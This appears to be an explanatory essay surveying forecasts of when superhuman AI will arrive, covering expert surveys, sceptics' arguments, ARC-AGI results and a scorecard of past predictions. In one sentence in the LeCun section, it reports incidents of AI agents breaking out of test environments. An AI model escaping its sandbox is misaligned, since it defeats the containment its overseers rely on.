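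The share of the panel that someone predicts will choose rapid progress equals the probability they give it only under special conditions, for instance if everyone on the panel is sure to agree and to be right. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. Another might think rapid progress 40% likely, and expect half the panel to recognise it if it happens and 5% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her answer would also be 23% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05).

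The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*. Both now describe the 23% as the expected share of panelists. The institute had a sensible reason for the original question, because a scenario that combines many claims rarely comes true in every detail, and a vote lets the institute score the forecasts in 2030. But nobody can work out from the answers how likely the experts actually thought rapid progress was.

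The later question about AGI also depends on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree. Here, 80% is an actual probability. However, if experts are slow to accept that AGI exists, a majority might not agree until some years after it arrives.

### Surveys that ask about methods or about other people

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about the route to AGI instead of its date. Of the 475 respondents to its March 2025 survey, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

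Critics of early forecasts often cite this figure, but it does not show when the 76% expect AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea that somebody will find by 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expects to wait a century. Bengio, for example, has argued that superhuman AI could come soon even if larger models are not enough. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Companies constantly change how they train their models, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much could change before an approach stopped being current. The result is still good evidence that most of these researchers doubted the simplest argument for early AGI, which is that companies can reach it by making the same kind of system bigger.

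People who work on national security gave much earlier dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. She considers this perhaps the survey's most important finding. It helps show what officials may be preparing for, but it is weak evidence about AI because the group was small, its members are not mainly AI researchers, and "AGI-like" could mean many things.

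Prediction market forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues found centred on the 2030s, fall between those of the security practitioners and the researchers. Market participants can change their forecasts on any day and stand to gain from being right. But market questions often use definitions of AGI that are easier to meet than HLMI, which may explain part of the difference from the researchers' forecasts.

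### Objections to the surveys

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that people who do not worry about AI may never have opened the invitation, and would probably have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues are similarly concerned that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Both effects would make the forecast dates too early.

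Nonresponse bias could be large. About 15% of the respondents who named years gave even odds of HLMI by 2030. If nobody who ignored the invitation shared that view, only about 2% of all the invited researchers would hold it. That is the extreme case, and the commenter acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps to reduce this kind of bias. The results also stayed stable when AI Impacts added new venues, which is mildly reassuring but can't rule out a bias that affects every venue equally.

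Another objection is that AI researchers have little practice at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill. LEAP offers a partial test, because its superforecasters have that skill. Their median for AGI is 2047, only three years before the experts' median, so inexperience alone does not explain why the researchers' dates are late. The superforecasters' forecasts give the late dates only limited support, however, because Todd found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts had.

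The answers also contradict one another. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions". The best-known example is the gap between tasks and occupations, and another concerns mathematics. Respondents thought AI would not be able to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until 2050. Yet they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, which would include solving such problems.

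Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may have been consistent. But a group that had thought carefully about both questions would have noticed that the part cannot arrive after the whole. The three-year difference is small, but it adds to the evidence that many respondents gave a quick impression. Quick impressions can still be informative, as the sharp change after ChatGPT suggests, but they are a poor basis for choosing between 2047 and 2073.

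Finally, AI now changes faster than organisers can publish survey results. In October 2025, AI Impacts still listed the results of its 2024 round as coming soon. LEAP is much quicker, but even its forecasts can become outdated before a wave closes. When the eighth wave opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about an hour and a half, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

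The panel gave its dates for AGI in those same weeks, six months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Its median of 2050 therefore predates the evidence that persuaded Patel and the AI Futures Project to expect automated AI research in 2027, and cannot show whether it would have persuaded the panel too.

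## The case for a later date

People who answer surveys give dates but rarely reasons, so the arguments for a later date come mostly from individual sceptics. Some think AI could take over AI research and still need years to master other work. Others think current methods lack an ability that making models larger won't add. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case less on what AI can do than on how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology.

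### From AI research to everything else

METR's report on Anthropic persuaded many forecasters that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was near. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who forecast later dates usually expect the obstacle to come between a SAR and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI). They argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which a company can't produce just by doing AI research faster. METR's findings give someone who held that view in October no reason to abandon it.

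An AI can test its own code in seconds, but a manager who reorganises a hospital's emergency department may wait a year for the results, and even then can't be sure that the reorganisation caused them. Running a million copies of an AI researcher would not shorten that wait. An AI company could simulate the department, but it would need to know how real departments behave to build a good simulation.

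Suppose the step from SAR to TED-AI would take human researchers six years, five on research and one waiting for results from the outside world. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the step takes a year and a half (5 ÷ 10 + 1). If research and waiting each take three years, the same speed-up leaves 3.3 years, and making the research a hundred times faster would save only about three more months. People who agree about how much AI will speed up research can therefore still disagree by years about when TED-AI will arrive.

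Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without a clear measure of success will hold AI back, but says he has not thought about it enough to join the debate. His other objections to the report, which concern computing power for experiments, are about how soon a SAR will arrive.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 might seem to refute the argument. AI produced a computer-checked solution to one Millennium Prize problem, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) suggests in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. As recently as August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had judged AI nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

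However, the argument predicts the fastest progress in mathematics, because mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In August, Anthropic produced a Lean proof of an earlier result of Claude's, which came out of an unsuccessful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in 2026 was consistent with the view that AI improves rapidly where a computer can check the work and slowly elsewhere.

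The proofs weaken the argument in one respect. A mathematician can use Lean to check a finished proof, but not to decide which approach deserves a month of work, and a difficult proof requires many such choices. AI may have learned some of this judgement only from feedback on which attempts succeeded. If so, it could learn judgement in other fields where only the final result is clear. But Alpöge took part in the work, so it is hard to know how much of the judgement was Claude's.

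There is less evidence about work with no clear right answer. A writer at Epoch AI gave AI several tasks from their own job and asked whether the results were good enough to use. One task was to reproduce an interactive web interface for a complex economic model. The AI's version worked, but many factual errors and some missing components made it unusable. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026, and even odds by late 2027. This is weak evidence about whole professions, since it comes from one person who made little effort to get the best from the AI. The AI's version could also be compared with the original interface, so the lack of a clear right answer can't fully explain the failure.

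Mowshowitz expects the step from a SAR to TED-AI to be quick, because a company that has a SAR can use it to build better AI. On this view, the shortage of data from other fields is a research problem of the kind a SAR would be good at solving. Human lawyers show that a solution is possible, since they become experts after reading far less text than a language model does. But they also need years of practice with real clients, and nobody knows how long even a superhuman researcher would take to find a method that learns as efficiently as people do.

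Tadepalli's argument would fail if an AI that had taken over AI research became an expert in law or management within months, using little new data from those fields. The argument would gain support if AI research became several times faster while AI's work in other professions kept improving at the same pace as before.

### Abilities that present methods may lack

If AI could learn a new job from as little experience as a person needs, the shortage of data would matter much less. The AI researcher François Chollet has spent years designing tests of this ability. He co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its tests, called ARC-AGI, use problems that are new to the AI but need little prior knowledge.

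In the first two versions, the AI is shown a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of simple video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

| Test | Earlier score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
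| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (every leading model, March 2026) | 100% |

Chollet changed his assessment of AI as scores rose. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet responded that everyone would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do (quoted in Willison, 2024). But in January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues still found in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI could reason well only in areas its knowledge already covered. ARC-AGI-3 appeared two months later. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's creators took AI's scores of below 1% as a sign of how far it was from human adaptability.

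Part of that gap came from the test's software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and compress long histories so the model could continue using them. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with the new settings.

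Better models closed most of the remaining gap. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September with OpenAI's memory features. Under the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, its best score was 62.7%. Memory mattered more than thinking time, since the model scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even at the lowest reasoning setting.

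The foundation had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games the AI could finish. It had tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is direct evidence against the view that language models can't learn efficiently from a little new experience.

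It is less clear how far this ability extends. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the foundation stresses that the real world is more complex and open-ended. It also published 25 of the games when it launched the test, so companies could train on similar ones. Learning a game within a single session also does not show that the model could build up expertise over months, as an employee does.

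Some weaker models that do well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 still fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in test setup may explain some of the gap, but it is still a reason not to infer a general ability from one kind of puzzle.

In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated Chollet's earlier remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. By then, Chollet's foundation was describing GPT-6 Astra as a major advance in AI's ability to generalise, though it did not consider the model AGI. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

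The foundation's staff had made clear in advance what a high score would mean, so a new test does not amount to moving the target. A developer of the games told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved test would show that AGI had not arrived, but that solving it would not be proof of AGI. No single score can therefore prove Chollet wrong. On the foundation's definition, he would have to concede once AI could learn any skill as efficiently as people do. The speed at which AI masters each new test is still informative. AI took about six months to master ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that even a real gap in its abilities may not delay progress for long.

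**LeCun and world models.** Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change after an action. An AI with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. In January, he told Fortune (2026) that AI would never reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone. AMI Labs plans to use video and to predict what will happen to objects rather than the colour of every pixel. In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called the idea that large language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

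At a conference in the summer of 2026, LeCun called language models "completely useless" on real signals such as those from industrial video sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He said this was why there were still no fully self-driving cars or household robots. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

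That exception covers much of the work an AI would have to do to take over AI research. LeCun's examples of failure also come mainly from the physical world, so they count against high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than against TED-AI. A company could build TED-AI before anyone builds a reliable household robot.

The ARC-AGI-3 results count against a broader version of his claim. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on each game's objects, rules and planned moves, and used them to plan. Those notes are a simple world model. But a small game with exact rules is much easier to model than a busy kitchen, so the results do not show that language models can learn to predict ordinary physical events.

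LeCun's claim would be wrong if a system built mainly on a language model could control a robot through unfamiliar household tasks, or plan reliably from live video. If AMI Labs succeeds, that would support his diagnosis, but it could also bring superhuman AI closer. According to Bengio, LeCun thought in 2023 that human-level AI might be anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. LeCun also has a commercial interest in language models failing, because AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative.

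Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blames recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of test environments on bad engineering and considers them entirely preventable. Someone could agree with him about that and still expect superhuman AI by 2030, although readers can easily mistake his lack of worry about AI for a forecast.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models are too unreliable, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, an approach he calls neurosymbolic AI. In July 2024, he predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out" (Marcus, 2024, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*).

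In November 2026, Marcus (2026) admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that high company valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He still considered the systems bad at following instructions, but most of his new case was financial. He pointed to falling share prices, high training costs and companies that had never shown they could make a steady profit. These problems could slow AI by cutting investment, but they are not evidence that the systems lack an ability, because strong competition can destroy profits even while the products improve.

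Marcus was at least partly right about symbols. Language models now write proofs that Lean can check, and Faisal credits symbolic reasoning with some of the progress on the ARC tests. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs to search for solutions to each game. But companies got these benefits by giving language models tools or training them to write code, and did not have to start again with a different kind of AI. The need for symbols therefore did not cause the long delay that Marcus's argument might suggest.

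Marcus has set out more clearly than most sceptics what would prove him wrong. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI. Marcus later made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet is fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

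In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. Marcus himself predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

A win for Marcus would be weak evidence that superhuman AI is decades away. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. Brundage would lose if AI did the other seven tasks but none of these, even if it could do most office jobs. It would be much more informative if Brundage won, because AI would have had to do at least one of the three hardest tasks.

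### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. They reject the view of AI as a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt the products early, and much later organisations change how they work to make full use of them.

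Narayanan illustrates this sequence in his slides. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is a product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and eventually people might have software made specially for them. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a better model speeds up only some of them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the way institutions work to keep adoption decades behind what AI can do.

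The adoption of electricity shows why the last stage can take so long. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before most of them rearranged their factories to get the full benefit. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic AI may likewise have to change its staffing, record-keeping and insurance before patients benefit much. Test scores don't measure how long these changes will take, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor consider them a poor guide to economic effects.

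The evidence on adoption in 2026 is mixed in the way this theory predicts. Williams describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history, while Marcus cites several studies in which companies got little return from their spending on AI. Both can be true, because a company can buy AI quickly but may need years to reorganise around it.

Marcus also mentions the "Klarna effect", named after a payments company, in which employers make extravagant claims for AI and later rehire people. This shows that some employers expected too much too soon, but it is weak evidence about employment as a whole. The rehiring would support Narayanan and Kapoor only if the AI did the work well but the company couldn't fit it into the business, which would make the problem adoption rather than the AI's ability.

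Employment is a poor measure of how close TED-AI is. AI could replace many people in routine jobs while it was still much worse than top experts, and it might replace few people at first even after surpassing those experts if customers, managers or regulators resisted. For example, an AI might surpass the best doctors at diagnosis in 2028 but not change most hospitals until the 2040s. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy even if Lifland and colleagues were right about TED-AI.

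Slow adoption could delay superhuman AI itself by reducing companies' income, and so the money they have for training, and by depriving them of data. If AI has to practise in real hospitals and law firms to become an expert, and those institutions take decades to adopt it, slow adoption would limit its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would then reinforce Tadepalli's.

Adoption has been fast inside AI companies, as the sevenfold rise in AI coding among OpenAI's heaviest users showed. These companies build the tools they use, know their weaknesses and don't need a regulator's permission to write code with them. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore weakest inside AI companies, which is where forecasts of a SAR in 2027 depend on fast adoption.

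A highly capable AI could also do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software, redesigning procedures and training staff. That would shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled people. It would do less to shorten delays that exist because people want time to test a system or decide who is liable for its mistakes. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that doesn't show the view is wrong.

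In a September 2025 companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their view had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. If a single product could change someone's view of where AI was heading, they argued, that view had rested on little evidence. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not make people abandon their thesis.

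The thesis is hard to test quickly. Its proponents acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. The clearest evidence against their view would be rapid change in the fields where they expect the longest delays, for example, if most hospitals or courts handed important decisions to AI within a few years of it becoming able to make them.

### Which doubts survive

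Williams, a philosopher who sympathises with the sceptics, thinks some of their doubts are still reasonable but that progress has made others outdated. He rejects descriptions of AI as a "stochastic parrot" or fancy autocomplete, and confident predictions that deep learning is about to hit a wall. He also rejects the idea that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could reproduce.

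He still doubts that AI will improve itself as fast, become as powerful or transform society as suddenly as the early camp expects. One of his reasons is that the early camp predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. This is a better reason to doubt an economic transformation by 2030 than to doubt that a company will build TED-AI by then, because the transformation requires both TED-AI, or something like it, and rapid change in the rest of the world.

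Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He thinks they show, at most, that the early camp is wrong about the speed and scale of AI progress but right about its direction. He concludes that sceptics should accept that the early camp might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

His distinction also shows that a sceptic who defends a date such as 2050 has to argue that the obstacles between SAR and TED-AI are both real and unusually hard to remove, even when far more research effort, much of it from AI, goes into removing them. A real obstacle might last only the two to five years given as plausible in Redwood Research's essay on mathematics, which also allowed for longer. A missing ability could delay AI for decades or, like the ability to learn unfamiliar games, for only a few months.

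## Have forecasts of AI been too slow or too bold?

Since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, and how quickly AI companies' revenue would grow. Company leaders have more often been too bold, and events also ran behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. For the argument about superhuman AI, it matters which of these mistakes carry over to longer forecasts.

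### The record by group

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He judged the forecasts of superforecasters and the public the slowest, those of AI experts somewhat better, and those of company leaders a little too optimistic. He was partly scoring his own predictions, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August. He reports that two of his five formal forecasts fell outside the ranges he gave, both because he expected too little.

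Other sources give more detail on the groups that Todd covers only briefly. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) summarises a survey about the coming year that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo grade *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote.

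| Group | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Experts, XPT tournament, 2022 | Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | yes, July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, XPT tournament, 2022 | Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | yes, July 2025 |
| Experts, LEAP, spring 2026 | Longest software task at 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
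| Superforecasters, LEAP, spring 2026 | Same | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Public, LEAP, spring 2026 | Same | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (hacking) at end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
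| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | in 2025 | missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | by end of 2025 | missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | in 2025 | missed |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's yearly revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

The revenue figures are annualised, which means they multiply a recent short period up to a full year.

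Todd's ranking does not fully fit the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. He writes that by April AI had reached the time horizon most people expected for the end of 2026. But in the Institute's figures, AI had passed only the public's median forecast by 8 May, though it had already made more than four-fifths of the progress that the experts expected for the whole year. The superforecasters predicted slightly more progress than the experts on this question, so they do not always expect the slowest progress.

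### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasts made in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were too slow on some measures of AI progress. Participants thought AI was very unlikely to reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. Participants also underestimated scores on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Across four AI questions, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

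Within about a year of the olympiad, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Fortune (2026) lists two: in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in July Anthropic's Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question in algebra. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September, when OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard mathematical description of moving fluids, can break down in some cases (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI released more than a hundred further solutions on 6 October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

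Hardly anyone had predicted this. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. AI did so 21 months later. The previous year's survey had given 2050, so the forecast had moved further from the actual date. LEAP's experts were bolder but still too slow. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, their median forecast in 2025 was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

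A small group on Metaculus also moved its forecast in the wrong direction. The question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is about a Millennium problem. In January 2025, the median of 14 forecasters was December 2033, with a 39% chance of success before 2030. By June 2026, after the olympiad and the Erdős result, the median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. There were still just 17 forecasters, so a few new arrivals could have caused the shift. The question also requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Publication can take years, so the forecast has not strictly failed.

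Low probabilities were right for a while. The 73 people who answered clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* on the same site gave only a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025, and it didn't. Forecasters correctly saw that AI was not yet close to doing so in 2025, but most of them then assumed it was decades away.

Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had suspected a large gap between the difficult problems with known answers that researchers use to test AI and problems that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

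Mathematicians followed the work more closely, and many of them were also surprised. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that they would have recommended the May proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. The same mathematician bet that progress was not about to level off, and was proved right within months. After the October announcement, Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens called one of OpenAI's theorems "a result that I thought was complete science fiction".

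### A survey that came close

Respondents to AI Digest's survey did much better. Most followed AI Digest, and about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far from a typical sample of researchers.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
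|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the combined forecast was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

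About a third of the respondents also gave 80% credible intervals. Across the five tests, these contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. Not everyone gave huge ranges, since only 70% of the intervals for Cybench contained the result. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents expected companies to hide high hacking scores on that test to avoid scrutiny.

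The respondents did worse on questions about the outside world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the right starting point would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

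At the turn of 2025, the median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year. More than half a year later, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and he was bolder than most of LEAP. The actual score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI news closely and thought HLMI was near, had the better forecast here, though they were self-selected.

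Todd thinks he went wrong partly by treating percentage points as equal steps. On a test where AI improves steadily, he argues, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. One way to allow for this is to track the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. During 2025 the FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another year at that rate would have taken the score to 96%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have found that the odds had only roughly doubled since, and would have predicted about 60%. Tracking the odds helps, but forecasters still have to decide which recent jumps to count as part of the trend.

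### When leaders and scenario writers were too bold

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven predictions it follows and counted four as misses. Three of the misses are the predictions by Amodei, Musk and Altman for 2025. The fourth is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should therefore stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

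The only correct forecast on record is the olympiad gold medal, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. He had bet on it against Paul Christiano. He could have made that bet without thinking the medal likely, as long as he thought Christiano's estimate of its probability was too low.

One success in five is a poor score, but the list covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold. It also counts a near miss the same as a distant one. Todd advises expecting whatever company leaders predict for the next six months to take between six and 18 months. That adjustment is too small for Musk's prediction. Almost a year after his deadline, even the forecasters with the earliest dates still placed AI smarter than any human in the future. Amodei's error is harder to measure because it depends on whose code one counts,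 and AI companies adopted coding agents much faster than most employers. Proportionally, though, these errors were smaller than that of the researchers who expected to wait almost 30 years for something that took less than two.

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed 13 months after its publication took about 20 months. The scenario has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65%, and between about August 2027 and December 2028 at 75%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they added a further delay that moved the 65% range to between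 mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The averages hide large differences, because the scenario was too bold about some abilities and too cautious about revenue. The main shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted. The scenario gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

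The grade also depends on the forecasters' own choices. Averaging over separate predictions instead of categories gives 75% rather than about 65%, and the median prediction came out at 84%. METR's time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published by mistake. They reported both figures and preferred the lower overall average, which suggests they were not grading themselves generously.

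*AI 2027* predicted the general character of 2025 well. Its scenario described personal-assistant agents that impressed people in demonstrations but struggled to win many users, and specialised coding agents that began to change programmers' work. This was closer to events than Altman's prediction for the same year, though it was *AI 2027* that critics treated as science fiction.

### Why the 2016 survey looked right

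Researchers' forecasts have not always been too slow. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey against what AI could do by 2023. Six had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late, with no clear lean either way. Researchers had expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% intervals.

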